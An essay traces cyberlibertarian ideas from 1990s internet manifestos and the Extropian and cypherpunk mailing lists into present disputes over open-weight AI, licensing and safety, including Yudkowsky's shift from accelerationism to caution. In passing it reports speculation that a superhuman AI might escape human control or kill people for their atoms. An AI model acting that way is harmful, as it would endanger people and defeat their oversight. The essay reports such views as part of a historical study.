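# Cyberlibertarian ideas in the politics of AI: openness, regulation and safety from the 1990s to 2026

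## What cyberlibertarianism is and who now argues over AI

Cyberlibertarianism is the view that digital technology is, or should be, largely beyond government control, and that people are freer as a result. It took shape in the United States in the first half of the 1990s, as the internet moved out of universities and into homes and businesses. Its supporters opposed censorship of online speech, special taxes on internet commerce, and government plans for access to encrypted messages. Much of their argument has returned in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), where companies, campaigners and legislators disagree about who may build and publish the most capable models, and whether anyone should need permission first.

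Critics coined the word "cyberlibertarianism", and few cyberlibertarians have applied it to themselves. Adam Thierer and Berin Szoka, two American advocates of free markets in technology, are exceptions. Thierer and Szoka (2009) defined it as the belief that individuals should be free to pursue their own tastes and interests online, whether they act as citizens, consumers, companies or collectives. They meant freedom from the state, and they expected voluntary and commercial remedies to fix online problems faster than official ones. Their definition is much tidier than the texts that had made the outlook famous some fifteen years earlier.

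### The manifestos of 1994 and 1996

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which included the Communications Decency Act, a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The next day John Perry Barlow sent out a reply by email from Davos, Switzerland, titled *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow was a former lyricist for the rock band the Grateful Dead and had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world that they had "no moral right to rule us" and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear".

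Barlow argued that governments could not enforce their laws online because users live in many jurisdictions at once, digital copies cost nothing to make, and people online have no bodies there for the police to seize. He named China, Germany and the United States among the countries building guard posts at the frontier of cyberspace, which he said might hold for a short time but would fail once digital media covered the world. His moral argument rested on consent, since nobody online had elected these governments or invited them in. He expected order to come from ethics, enlightened self-interest and the Golden Rule.

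Barlow's "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" is less absolute than its reputation. It declared only "our virtual selves" immune from government rule and accepted that governments would go on ruling bodies. That is a large concession, because governments can still fine or imprison the people who use the internet and own its servers.

Eighteen months earlier the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington research group, had issued a longer and more businesslike manifesto, *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, better known by its subtitle as the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age. In it, Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) divided history into three waves: farming, mass industry and a coming knowledge economy. They argued that bureaucracy suited factories but would only slow an economy in which products and communities were becoming more varied. They called for "massively deregulating"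 telecommunications and computing, and expected future government to be perhaps half its existing size, or smaller.

Yet they gave this smaller government a long list of jobs. The transition would need "a level of government activity not seen since the New Deal". Officials would have to define property rights in software, the radio spectrum and cyberspace. They would also have to replace price regulation of telephone and cable companies with antitrust law, and rewrite tax rules that made businesses write off computing equipment far more slowly than it lost its value.

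The two manifestos differ on property. Barlow told governments that their legal concepts of property did not apply online because those concepts were based on matter, and there was no matter in cyberspace. Dyson and colleagues wrote that defining property rights in cyberspace was perhaps the most urgent task of government information policy. They still quoted with approval Barlow's suggestion on copyright that authors might earn their living from live service, as doctors and performing musicians do.

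Thierer and Szoka later treated neither text as central to cyberlibertarianism. They classed Barlow's as "Internet exceptionalism", the belief that the internet has changed history so deeply that governments should take special care before intervening in it, and they found only hints of cyberlibertarian thinking in the Magna Carta. The distinction also applies to AI. Someone who wants AI left alone because it is new and poorly understood may now agree with someone who distrusts economic regulation of any kind, but they will disagree once AI is no longer new.

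### The critics who named it

In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), an essay for the British magazine Mute, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described Silicon Valley's outlook as a hybrid of hippie self-reliance and market economics. They argued that the two were held together by hostility to the state and a belief that technology by itself drives political progress. Barbrook later discussed the essay's debt to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* in an interview with Schneider, *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023). Silicon Valley's boosters called the essay the work of "looney lefties", according to the abstract of its reissue, *The Internet Revolution*. Thomas Streeter's *That Deep Romantic Chasm* also describes a fusion of counterculture and libertarianism, but traces much of its appeal to a romantic idea of the individual and self-expression. That may explain why it attracted people with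 little interest in free-market economics.

Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology, coined the term cyberlibertarianism in "Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community" (1997). His main target was the Magna Carta manifesto. *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010) reposts passages in which Winner complained that the manifesto claimed for giant companies the freedoms that most people readily grant to individuals. He argued that when the manifesto said the people own cyberspace, it meant private ownership by telecommunications firms. He pointed to its remark that forcing cable and telephone companies to compete instead of letting them collaborate was "socially elitist".

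The manifesto does contain the remark, which is hard to reconcile with the praise of competition around it. Dyson and colleagues wanted to join the telephone companies' fibre to the cables that already ran into 57 million homes, because they thought abundant bandwidth would end the network owners' control over programming. Winner responded by pointing to the media mergers of the mid-1990s, such as Disney's with ABC, which put distribution and content under the same owners. The manifesto's call for antitrust law weakens his charge but does not refute it.

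David Golumbia, an English professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, wrote a long book on Winner's term, *Cyberlibertarianism: The Right-Wing Politics of Digital Technology*, which came out in 2024, a year after his death. He defined cyberlibertarians as people who believe that digital technology is, or should be, outside the control of elected governments, and the Publishers Weekly review of the book opens with that definition. But he applied the term much more broadly than the definition suggests. Patrick Anderson (2025), in *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, lists dozens of the people and organizations Golumbia included, from Google and Facebook to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Wikipedia and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig, Tim Wu and Yochai Benkler.

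Thierer and Szoka had listed the last three, Lessig, Wu and Benkler, as leading "cyber-collectivists", their word for the opposite camp. Golumbia would answer that the vocabulary of openness and freedom leads people to market conclusions whether they intend it or not, and he did say that many followers were unaware of whom they served. But his category includes both the declared cyberlibertarians and the people they regard as their chief adversaries, so knowing that someone belongs to it reveals little about what that person wants from the law.

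### Four claims

It is more useful to ask which claims a person accepts. Four claims appear throughout the 1990s debates and again in the disputes over AI, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

The prediction that governments cannot control networks has fared badly. According to a review by the law professor Orin Kerr, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?* works through nine examples of territorial governments regulating the internet and concludes that the pioneers' vision of a network beyond territorial law never came true. Even two of the early successes that Thierer and Szoka credit to cyberlibertarianism were acts of government. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that had provoked Barlow, and Section 230, part of the same statute as those rules, protects websites from most liability for what their users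 post. In Cato Unbound's *I Still Believe* (2006), Barlow looked back on the "foolish" 1990s and asked whether the giants of his Declaration had asserted their authority "without much inconvenience".

A weaker version still holds, which is that control is difficult and incomplete. In AI, this applies most clearly to open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or modify it, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. Once thousands of people have copies, no government can easily recall them. The developer of a closed model, which customers can reach only through the company's servers, can still change it or switch it off.

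One argument against requiring advance approval for new technology is that it does more harm than good. Under the corresponding rule, now called permissionless innovation, anyone may launch a new technology without prior approval, and courts and regulators deal with harms afterwards. Dyson and colleagues argued for this rule from the history of computing. IBM held over half the world market in 1980, but start-ups selling personal computers then overtook the established firms. Dyson and colleagues argued that the field moved too fast for regulators to manage, even if they had been paying attention. Computer networks also grew quickly, without the restraints placed on telephones, broadcasting and cable.

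The comparison leaves out that government, though it did not license networks, paid for much of the internet's early development. A remedy after the fact also assumes a harm that a court can recognise and a defendant who can pay for it. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty billing system. Much of the present argument is about whether it is reasonable for the worst things an AI system might do.

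Golumbia wrote that cyberlibertarians alternate between the view that governments cannot regulate digital technology and the view that they must not be allowed to, and he considered the two ideas in real ways incompatible. They are logically compatible, however, because a law can fail to achieve its aim and still do harm. Thierer and Szoka, for example, argued both that people should be free to do what they want with their money and that nobody is likely to shut internet gambling down entirely. But not everyone holds both claims. The same two writers ended with a pessimistic forecast, in which governments bring the internet "under their thumbs", and an optimistic one, in which technology outpaces them. They did not choose between the two, and their case against regulation does not depend on either.

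Golumbia's charge has more force as a complaint about how people argue. Barlow denied that there was any government enforcement to fear in cyberspace. If he was right, he had little reason for alarm, yet in the email he sent out with the Declaration, he called the new law an atrocity and protested at a $250,000 penalty for a swear word.

The belief that government is powerless may also discourage people from working to improve the law, since those who expect it to fail have little reason to spend years on it. Lessig had written that citizens who resent a restriction on their liberty should mobilise to remove it, and that he would rather they earned their freedom this way than through a technological trick. In Cato Unbound's *How to Get What We All Want* (2009), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain guessed that a cyberlibertarian would want that freedom by any means available. He observed that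 cyberlibertarians play down the role of government, sometimes because they think it comparatively powerless on a global internet.

In AI policy, the difference determines which evidence is relevant. Evidence about chips, data centres and downloads helps to assess an opponent's claim that a licensing law could never work, while the objection that the law would work but crush small developers calls for evidence about the cost of compliance.

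A more technical claim, that publishing code is speech, came out of litigation over encryption exports in the 1990s. The argument is that the First Amendment of the US Constitution protects software because programmers publish it partly to show other people how to do something. Neither manifesto makes this legal argument, though Dyson and colleagues called software "a special form of electronic knowledge". Golumbia replied that software already has the same protection as speech so far as it resembles speech, and that advocates of the argument seldom show how far it does. Showing this may be harder for model weights than for an ordinary program, because a person can learn almost nothing from reading a file of billions of numbers.

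The last claim is that spreading a technology widely checks concentrated power. Dyson and colleagues proposed this as a test for legislation, in which good policies "spread power" to the people closest to a decision. The mergers that Winner cited are one objection. Galloway raises a technical one in *The Uses of Disorder*, a mostly sympathetic review of Golumbia's book. The internet's protocols supposedly have no central authority, but standards bodies govern them, and much of the network runs on Amazon's servers. An open design can therefore coexist with concentrated ownership, so the effect of releasing a model depends partly on who has the computers to run it and who can afford to train the next one.

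### Civil liberties and free markets

The tradition has a civil-liberties strand and a market strand. The civil-liberties strand concerns speech, privacy and limits on state surveillance, and its best-known organisation is the EFF. The market strand concerns free enterprise and freedom from economic regulation, and is most common among venture capitalists and free-market institutes. Thierer and Szoka argue that the two are inseparable because denying people either economic or social freedom will eventually harm the other.

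The record of the 1990s counts against treating the two strands as one. Both opposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, but they disagreed about access to the networks themselves. The EFF's Mitch Kapor and Jerry Berman wanted a network that, "properly constructed and regulated", would be open to everyone who wished to speak or publish. Dyson and colleagues quoted them and asked whether such a network would harm the rights of people building closed ones. By 2009 Thierer and Szoka were calling open-access rules "infrastructure socialism", and they preferred industry self-regulation to privacy law. Some people saw the difference at the time. In *Save the Wave*, an open letter of the 1990s, Carol congratulated internet users on defending their privacy but called the philosophy of Dyson and colleagues' Magna Carta "Libertarian-Lite" and "a clunker".

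Golumbia thought the difference mattered less than it seemed, because the civil-liberties groups serve business anyway. He argued that the EFF denounces regulation as government surveillance but stays silent about companies that make money from their users' data. Publishers Weekly counted this among the book's most persuasive portions. Golumbia made a similar case about the 2012 campaign against two anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA. In Galloway's summary, that campaign served the new titans of Silicon Valley at the expense of Hollywood. Golumbia's general thesis was that cyberlibertarianism is "a less explicit outer shell of neoliberalism", the politics of markets and deregulation.

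Reviewers thought Golumbia's evidence did not fully support his thesis. The sources of political money are hard to trace, and Publishers Weekly noted that he had to rely on circumstantial evidence about the EFF. Galloway agreed with most of the book but thought that many of its targets were ordinary liberals, and that its argument was easy to apply to Elon Musk and Peter Thiel but laboured when applied to the writer Cory Doctorow.

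Anderson wrote scathingly that Golumbia failed to separate corporations from activists and, by calling cyberlibertarianism "inchoate", excused himself from reading what its supposed adherents had written. Anderson has a stake in this, since Golumbia had attacked his research on the cypherpunks, the encryption activists of the 1990s, but anyone can check his corrections. Golumbia cited an appeals court's ruling in *Hepting v. AT&T* as approval of the bulk collection of telephone records by the National Security Agency (NSA). The article he gave as his source is about a different lawsuit, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. Anderson is also wrong when he adds that the appeals court never ruled on *Hepting*. In 2011 it upheld a lower court's dismissal of the case, without approving the surveillance.

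*Hepting* is also good evidence against Golumbia's larger charge. The EFF brought the class action in 2006 on behalf of AT&T's customers, because the company had cooperated with the NSA's surveillance. The lower court dismissed the case in 2009, after Congress had given telecommunications companies retroactive immunity, but the EFF kept appealing until the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2012. The EFF also sued the NSA itself. An industry front would be unlikely to sue one of the largest firms in the industry. One could reply that the suit attacked AT&T for serving the state, while Golumbia's complaint was about companies that gather data for their own profit. But "silent" is too strong even there, because the EFF distributes Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks commercial trackers. The remaining evidence is that the EFF and Google sometimes want the same outcome, as they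 did over SOPA, which does not show that one works for the other.

### The four groups in the AI disputes

Open-source advocates want developers to publish AI models so that other people can study, adapt and run them. They include programmers, academics and companies that gain from free models. Most of the models they defend are open-weight rather than strictly open-source, because few developers also release their training data. The advocates' main argument is that distributing models widely checks power.

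Accelerationists want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. Many take their name from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. Opposition to prior approval is central to their position. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a variant called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular.

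Civil liberties groups such as the EFF and the ACLU worry mainly about the state. They fear AI-powered surveillance and laws that would let officials decide which software people may publish, so the argument that code is speech matters a great deal to them. Unlike most accelerationists, they often favour legal limits on particular uses of AI, such as police facial recognition.

Safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm, including loss of human control, and how to prevent it. They disagree with cyberlibertarians mainly over whether developers should need approval in advance, because lawsuits come too late to prevent irreversible harm. Many want frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, to undergo safety tests before release. They tend to judge open weights by marginal risk, the danger that a released model adds beyond what existing tools already make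 possible. A researcher who applies that test can welcome the release of most models and oppose the release of a few.

Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Buterin writes open-source software, and d/acc grew partly out of his worry about the risks of AI. Some early safety researchers spent part of the 1990s on the mailing list of the Extropians, a largely libertarian circle of technological optimists, so they know firsthand the tradition they now often oppose.

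### Telling influence from resemblance

An argument about AI in 2025 may match an argument about the internet in 1995 because someone carried it from one debate to the other, or because similar circumstances led people to the same idea independently. Fred Turner, a historian of Silicon Valley's culture, faced this question when he studied the 1990s habit of describing cyberspace as a frontier. Several critics had seen the habit as the return of an old theme in American literature. In *Cyberspace as the New Frontier*, Turner traced it to the deliberate efforts of a particular community of computer manufacturers, software developers, consultants and academics. Arguments about AI can be traced the same way, by looking for the people who brought them from earlier debates.

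Sometimes the same people take part in both debates. Thierer, co-author of the 2009 definition, later wrote about AI regulation. His career directly connects the two debates, but people change their minds, and a career alone can't prove that earlier beliefs led to later ones. The same organisations may also take part in both. The EFF has outlived Barlow, and an organisation keeps its lawyers, precedents and habits of argument after its founders have gone.

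Explicit citation is another kind of evidence, where an advocate names a statute, court case or campaign of the 1990s as the model to follow. Dyson and colleagues give a small example from the period itself when they quote Barlow by name on copyright. Citations need some care as evidence, because advocates also choose precedents for their effect on an audience, after reaching their view for other reasons. Evidence that a text circulated needs more care. In January 1995 Moore (1995) sent *Magna Carta Analyzed*, a detailed analysis of the Magna Carta, to the cypherpunks' mailing list. The list's readers therefore knew of the manifesto within months, but this does not show how many of them accepted it.

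The weakest evidence is a similar argument without any of these links. Opposition to licensing is much older than the internet. Thierer and Szoka trace their own intellectual ancestry from John Locke and John Stuart Mill to Friedrich Hayek, and an AI company's lobbyist could have taken the argument from any of them, or from the company's financial interests. Galloway, noting that Golumbia's book leaves AI out, called current AI "inherently cyberlibertarian" because it depends on huge stocks of data free from copyright restrictions. There is a likeness, but Thierer and Szoka report that cyberlibertarians are deeply divided over copyright, and AI companies have a plain commercial reason to want free training data.

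## The extropian and cypherpunk mailing lists of the 1990s

Several people who later shaped thinking about advanced AI wrote under their own names to two email lists of the 1990s, one for Extropians and one for cypherpunks. Their participation links cyberlibertarianism to the AI debate more firmly than similar arguments alone could. Public archives still hold many of the messages. Some contain arguments that superhuman AI should arrive as soon as possible, as accelerationists now believe, and others contain the doubts from which AI safety research grew. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his teens for developing such AI quickly, but later became the best-known advocate of caution.

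### The Extropians and spontaneous order

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want technology to free humans from ageing, death and other biological limits. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. Their email list was running by 1991, and the philosopher Max More founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Morrow in 1992, according to the sociologist James Hughes's history, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (IEET).

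In July 1996 More posted the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), for newer subscribers. It listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Most of the politics is in spontaneous order, which he defined as support for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes". He argued that no group of experts can understand a whole economy well enough to run it, and that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He thought humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which autonomous agents share power and the market coordinates their plans.

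The argument about prices is Friedrich Hayek's, and The Observer (1995) had already named Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand among the movement's sources. More's reading list includes Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Alvin Toffler's *Powershift*. Toffler co-wrote the Magna Carta manifesto of 1994, so the Extropians were reading at least one of the Washington cyberlibertarians. They applied market ideas more widely than he did. More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that private ownership of resources might help the environment, and the reporter understood this to include the air.

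More also promised to resist anyone who used state power to impose a judgment of safety or effectiveness on people experimenting on themselves. This argument against prior approval is fairly strong when the person who takes a drug also bears the consequences. But the builders of a superhuman AI would be taking a risk on everyone else's behalf, and More did not explain how his rule would apply to them. Safety researchers and accelerationists today could each quote part of a sentence saying that Extropians favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but would not "stifle evolutionary advancement".

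### The cypherpunks and crypto anarchy

The cypherpunks wanted everyone to have strong encryption. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, read a manifesto at their founding meeting in September 1992 and emailed it to the list that November. He had written it quickly in 1988. In *Cyphernomicon*, his long guide to the group's ideas, he admitted to mimicking the style of the *Communist Manifesto* for ironic reasons.

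*The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992) predicted that encryption would let people trade and sign contracts without ever learning each other's legal identity, and that states would then lose much of their power to tax, regulate business and keep secrets. May expected governments to object that drug dealers and tax evaders would use the technology. He conceded that many such concerns would be valid and foresaw anonymous markets for assassination and extortion, but he thought none of this would stop the technology from spreading.

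Eric Hughes, who founded the group with May, wrote a milder statement, *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, in March 1993. It defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively. Hughes argued that governments and companies would not grant privacy out of kindness, so people had to build it themselves. His line "Cypherpunks write code" became the group's motto, and they gave their code away worldwide. Hughes did not much care who disapproved, because he thought nobody could destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system. He also expected laws against cryptography to reach no further than a nation's border. American programmers soon tested such laws in court.

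May wrote to both lists. In November 1993 Greg Downing, who had been reading the Extropians list for some time, observed that everyone there seemed to think government intervention was undesirable, and asked what they proposed to do about it. May (1993) replied that strong cryptography would weaken the state, perhaps abruptly, and gave him the address of the Cypherpunks list. He warned that not everyone on it was an anarcho-capitalist, since many members were interested only in privacy and others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

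May had little interest in the "Singularity", the Extropians' word for the point at which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. He preferred to speak of a "crypto phase change". The revolution he envisioned concerned taxes, contracts and black markets, and did not require a new kind of mind.

### Who wrote to the lists

For most of the Extropians, the evidence that they were on the list comes from their own messages. Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment, was looking through his old posts when he recalled in a message to the list that he had joined in August 1991 (Finney, 1996). The economist Robin Hanson was arguing on the list by the summer of 1996. That November, Yudkowsky (1996) told an outsider in *Nanotechnology* that he subscribed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was debating superintelligence with Yudkowsky by December 1998.

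Second-hand evidence places Nick Szabo, known for the idea of smart contracts, and the cryptographer Wei Dai on the Extropians list. CryptoCoinsNews names both among the experts who discussed cryptography there, and reports that Szabo spoke at the Extropy Institute's conference in 2001. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts all six as prominent members. Its author read through the archive and was constantly surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI risk was already there in 1996.

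The cypherpunk connection is clearest for Finney and Dai. Finney helped develop PGP, an early program for encrypting email, and wrote about electronic cash for the Extropians' magazine in 1993, as the contents page in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* shows. Dai announced his digital currency design on the Cypherpunks list. Szabo worked on the same problems. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom belong mainly to the Extropian side, and sharing a list with some cypherpunks is not enough to make them cypherpunks.

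### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky grew up with much of the Extropians' outlook before he met them. In *Raised in Technophilia*, on the site Read the Sequences, he recalled his father saying that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. The book is also on More's reading list.

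In November 1996, aged 17, he posted an exchange with a reader of his website, Tim Freeman. Freeman cared more about maximizing the probability of reaching the Singularity than about when it happened. He pointed out that nobody knew how to build a stable society of enhanced humans. He also passed on an argument from Eric Drexler, the pioneer of nanotechnology, that starting early leaves more time to plan, because progress will be slower while the supporting technology is still primitive.

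Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, answered that the fastest route to superhuman minds was also the most probable one, because humanity was short of time. "The Powers will be ethical," he wrote of these minds, and he was surer of this than of the next sunrise. He thought they would kill people for their atoms only if human survival somehow threatened them and human life had no meaning.

His whole plan depended on that belief. If superhuman minds are certain to be good, delay causes deaths without any benefit, and safety research is a waste of time. This was accelerationism a quarter of a century before e/acc had a name. E/acc has other sources, including the philosopher Nick Land, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that its founders had read Yudkowsky's old posts. But the position had already appeared on the list, where More's optimism supported it.

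Yudkowsky later explained that he had reached this view by generalizing from himself. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he thought it obvious that intelligence and morality rise together. He concluded that superintelligence would imply "supermorality", as he put it in an essay on Read the Sequences. By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he disowned in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had reasoned that if anything truly has value, a superintelligence will probably discover it, and if nothing does, a world that AI destroys is no worse than the present one. He should therefore build the AI in either case. The argument is incomplete, because a mind could discover what is valuable and have no motive to act on it.

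In 1998 Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligent minds would be moral. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," he wrote, and pointed to very intelligent people who are also wicked. In the message Bostrom was answering, Yudkowsky (1998) had already written that "we have a REAL problem" if morality did not bind the new minds, though he thought this unlikely.

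In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which originally still aimed to bring AI about sooner. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether such an AI would be benevolent and how to design one that was. He had started to study how to give an AI good values before he fully gave up hope that it would find them on its own. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the change in his thinking to between about 2000 and 2003. He wrote his account of it several years later, and people tend to tidy their own histories, but the 1996 messages support his main point.

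He gave up the belief that greater intelligence brings good values. He still thought that superhuman AI was possible, that it might arrive very suddenly and that it would decide humanity's future. Without the guarantee of good values, those expectations became reasons for alarm. Others had worried about thinking machines before him, but few had worked full-time on designing a safe one.

Yudkowsky kept much of his libertarianism. When the journalist John Horgan asked what he would do as King of the World, he said that one test of whether people are libertarians is whether, on gaining power, they think first of laws to pass or laws to repeal. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* he denied being an absolute libertarian, but he wanted a world where an unemployed person could drive someone to work for five dollars without needing a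 licence or losing benefits. But in 2023 he called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI models, backed by air strikes on data centres that defied it. A libertarian can hold both views if the usual remedies for a mistake, such as competition and lawsuits, depend on people surviving it.

### Wei Dai, from digital money to decision theory

Wei Dai came to AI risk from the cypherpunk movement. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a currency without a bank. In one version, every participant keeps a record of how much money belongs to each pseudonym. Participants create money by publishing the solution to a problem that takes a lot of computing power to solve, and spend it by broadcasting a signed message, after which everyone updates their records. Dai began the proposal by saying he was fascinated by May's crypto anarchy, in which government would be "permanently forbidden and permanently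 unnecessary". The Bitcoin white paper cited b-money ten years later.

Dai never built it. He later explained that he had grown somewhat disillusioned with crypto anarchy by the time he finished writing the proposal. He had also become interested in how a reasoner should make decisions when several copies of it might exist. In 2009 he set out what became known as updateless decision theory on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had founded.

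A conventional agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes, then picks the action with the best expected result. Dai's agent instead chooses whichever rule for turning observations into actions would do best across all the situations it might have faced. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails and considers only what happens next will refuse, since paying gains it nothing. But before the toss, the rule of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so Dai's agent pays.

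The puzzle is more realistic for software than for people, because a program can run in many copies and others can predict what it will do by reading its code. Anyone who hopes to design a superhuman AI, or to forecast what one will do, needs to know how such a program should make decisions. Dai concluded that philosophy was far from ready. He has argued that people don't understand their own values, or their methods of settling philosophical questions, well enough to pass them on to a machine.

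Dai took a second route from the lists to AI safety. He started independently of Yudkowsky, from money and probability rather than from a plan to build AI. His later work was less independent, since he took part in the same discussions as Yudkowsky and developed his decision theory partly in response to Yudkowsky's.

### Knowledge that is dangerous to publish

The founders of AI safety research inherited a good deal from the lists, but they broke with the cypherpunks over publication. In a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, Bostrom gave that name to the risk that true information will spread and either cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an obvious example, but an idea without details can also be hazardous because it may show people where to look. MIRI acted on this worry in 2018 by announcing that it would keep most of its new research private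 by default.

May had accepted that some information does harm. He expected military secrets and stolen material to circulate, and he welcomed the change anyway. Hughes wrote "Information does not just want to be free, it longs to be free" as a warning, though it sounds like a demand for openness. Anyone who learns a secret may repeat it, and Hughes opposed any restriction on speech, so he thought people who want to protect a secret must reveal as little as possible from the start.

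Safety researchers reason similarly about model weights, where the important decision comes before release. Hughes's principles allow an AI laboratory to keep its weights to itself. He would disagree with the safety researchers if a government ordered another laboratory to withhold weights it wanted to publish.

A cypherpunk could add that someone else will soon make the same discovery, that defenders need it as much as attackers do, and that whoever decides what is too dangerous to publish gains a power that outsiders cannot easily check. Computer security supports the point about defenders, since researchers routinely publish the flaws they find, usually after giving the maker time to fix them. The comparison is weaker for a virus, which has no maker to issue a patch. So the cypherpunk rule seems right where defences can catch up quickly, but reckless elsewhere. The opposite reasoning has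 led Bostrom to ask whether some inventions might require surveillance of everybody, which is roughly the outcome a cypherpunk would expect.

### Gebru and Torres on the TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, treat the descendants of the Extropians as one movement. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a near relative of Extropianism, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence to transform the world. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

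In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that each ideology grew out of earlier ones and that the same people shaped several of them. Torres sees the ideologies together as a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, but grants that profit matters too. On this view, accelerationists and the people who fear extinction belong to one movement, since both expect advanced technology to bring a utopia in space. Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper goes further and traces the values behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

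Critics reply that people who belonged to the same groups did not necessarily share a doctrine. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligence can spread through space, but points out that Democrats and Republicans share assumptions too. Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Against TESCREALISM* that common ancestry doesn't show a shared doctrine either, because a movement doesn't inherit every opinion of the people who influenced it. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left that the label hides the progressive wing of each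 philosophy, and they were still contesting the label in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

The archives support Gebru and Torres on ancestry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make AI risk academically respectable, were both arguing on the Extropians list in the 1990s. Torres notes that Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name, is also a former Extropian. But Torres gets one part of the sequence wrong by crediting longtermists with pioneering AI safety and dating longtermism to the early 2010s. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* came out about ten years earlier.

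The archives are much weaker evidence of a shared doctrine. Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later in the article as anyone "linked to" more than one of the ideologies. The difference matters because the archives contain many links between people who disagreed. Goertzel himself attacked the Extropians' outlook as "Social-Darwinist" in *The Extropian Creed*. Bostrom doubted that superintelligence would be moral. In September 1996, Hanson questioned whether a superintelligence would understand itself any better than humans understand themselves, or gain much if it did. He and Yudkowsky were still arguing about self-improving AI years later, and their arguments were published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

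Even the extropians' principles were unsettled. When More posted them, Hanson (1996) replied that he had long wondered how far members really held them in common. He guessed that members shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future. Finney checked a 1991 version and found that it did not include spontaneous order. In September 1996 More decided to replace spontaneous order with "self-ownership", which still included free markets. A later version has "Open Society" instead, with a gloss about information and democracy (Christian Transhumanism Wiki, *Principles of Extropy*), whereas in 1996 democracy had been something to evolve away from.

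The charge of eugenics needs separate evidence. In the mid-1990s Bostrom sent the list a message that used a racial slur and asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message, though Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. The message shows that someone prominent voiced such ideas on the list. However, More's principles rejected coercion for the supposed good of the whole, which was how earlier eugenicists had justified forced sterilisation. Torres's description of transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", meaning a voluntary kind, allows for this difference. But neither Bostrom's message nor More's principles show what motivates engineers at AI companies thirty years later. Gebru and Torres's claim is narrower than some of their critics suggest, and a summary by Globaia notes that many people who work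 on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

The acronym also leaves out much of the history of cyberlibertarianism, and it has no letter for the cypherpunks. Torres lists perpetual progress, self-transformation, rational thinking and intelligent technology as the values that Extropianism passed on, but omits the free market. Yet in 1993 Downing thought opposition to government was the one thing everybody on the mailing list agreed about. It is also the issue on which Yudkowsky has moved furthest from the Extropians, since he would now have governments forbid the machine he once hoped to build.

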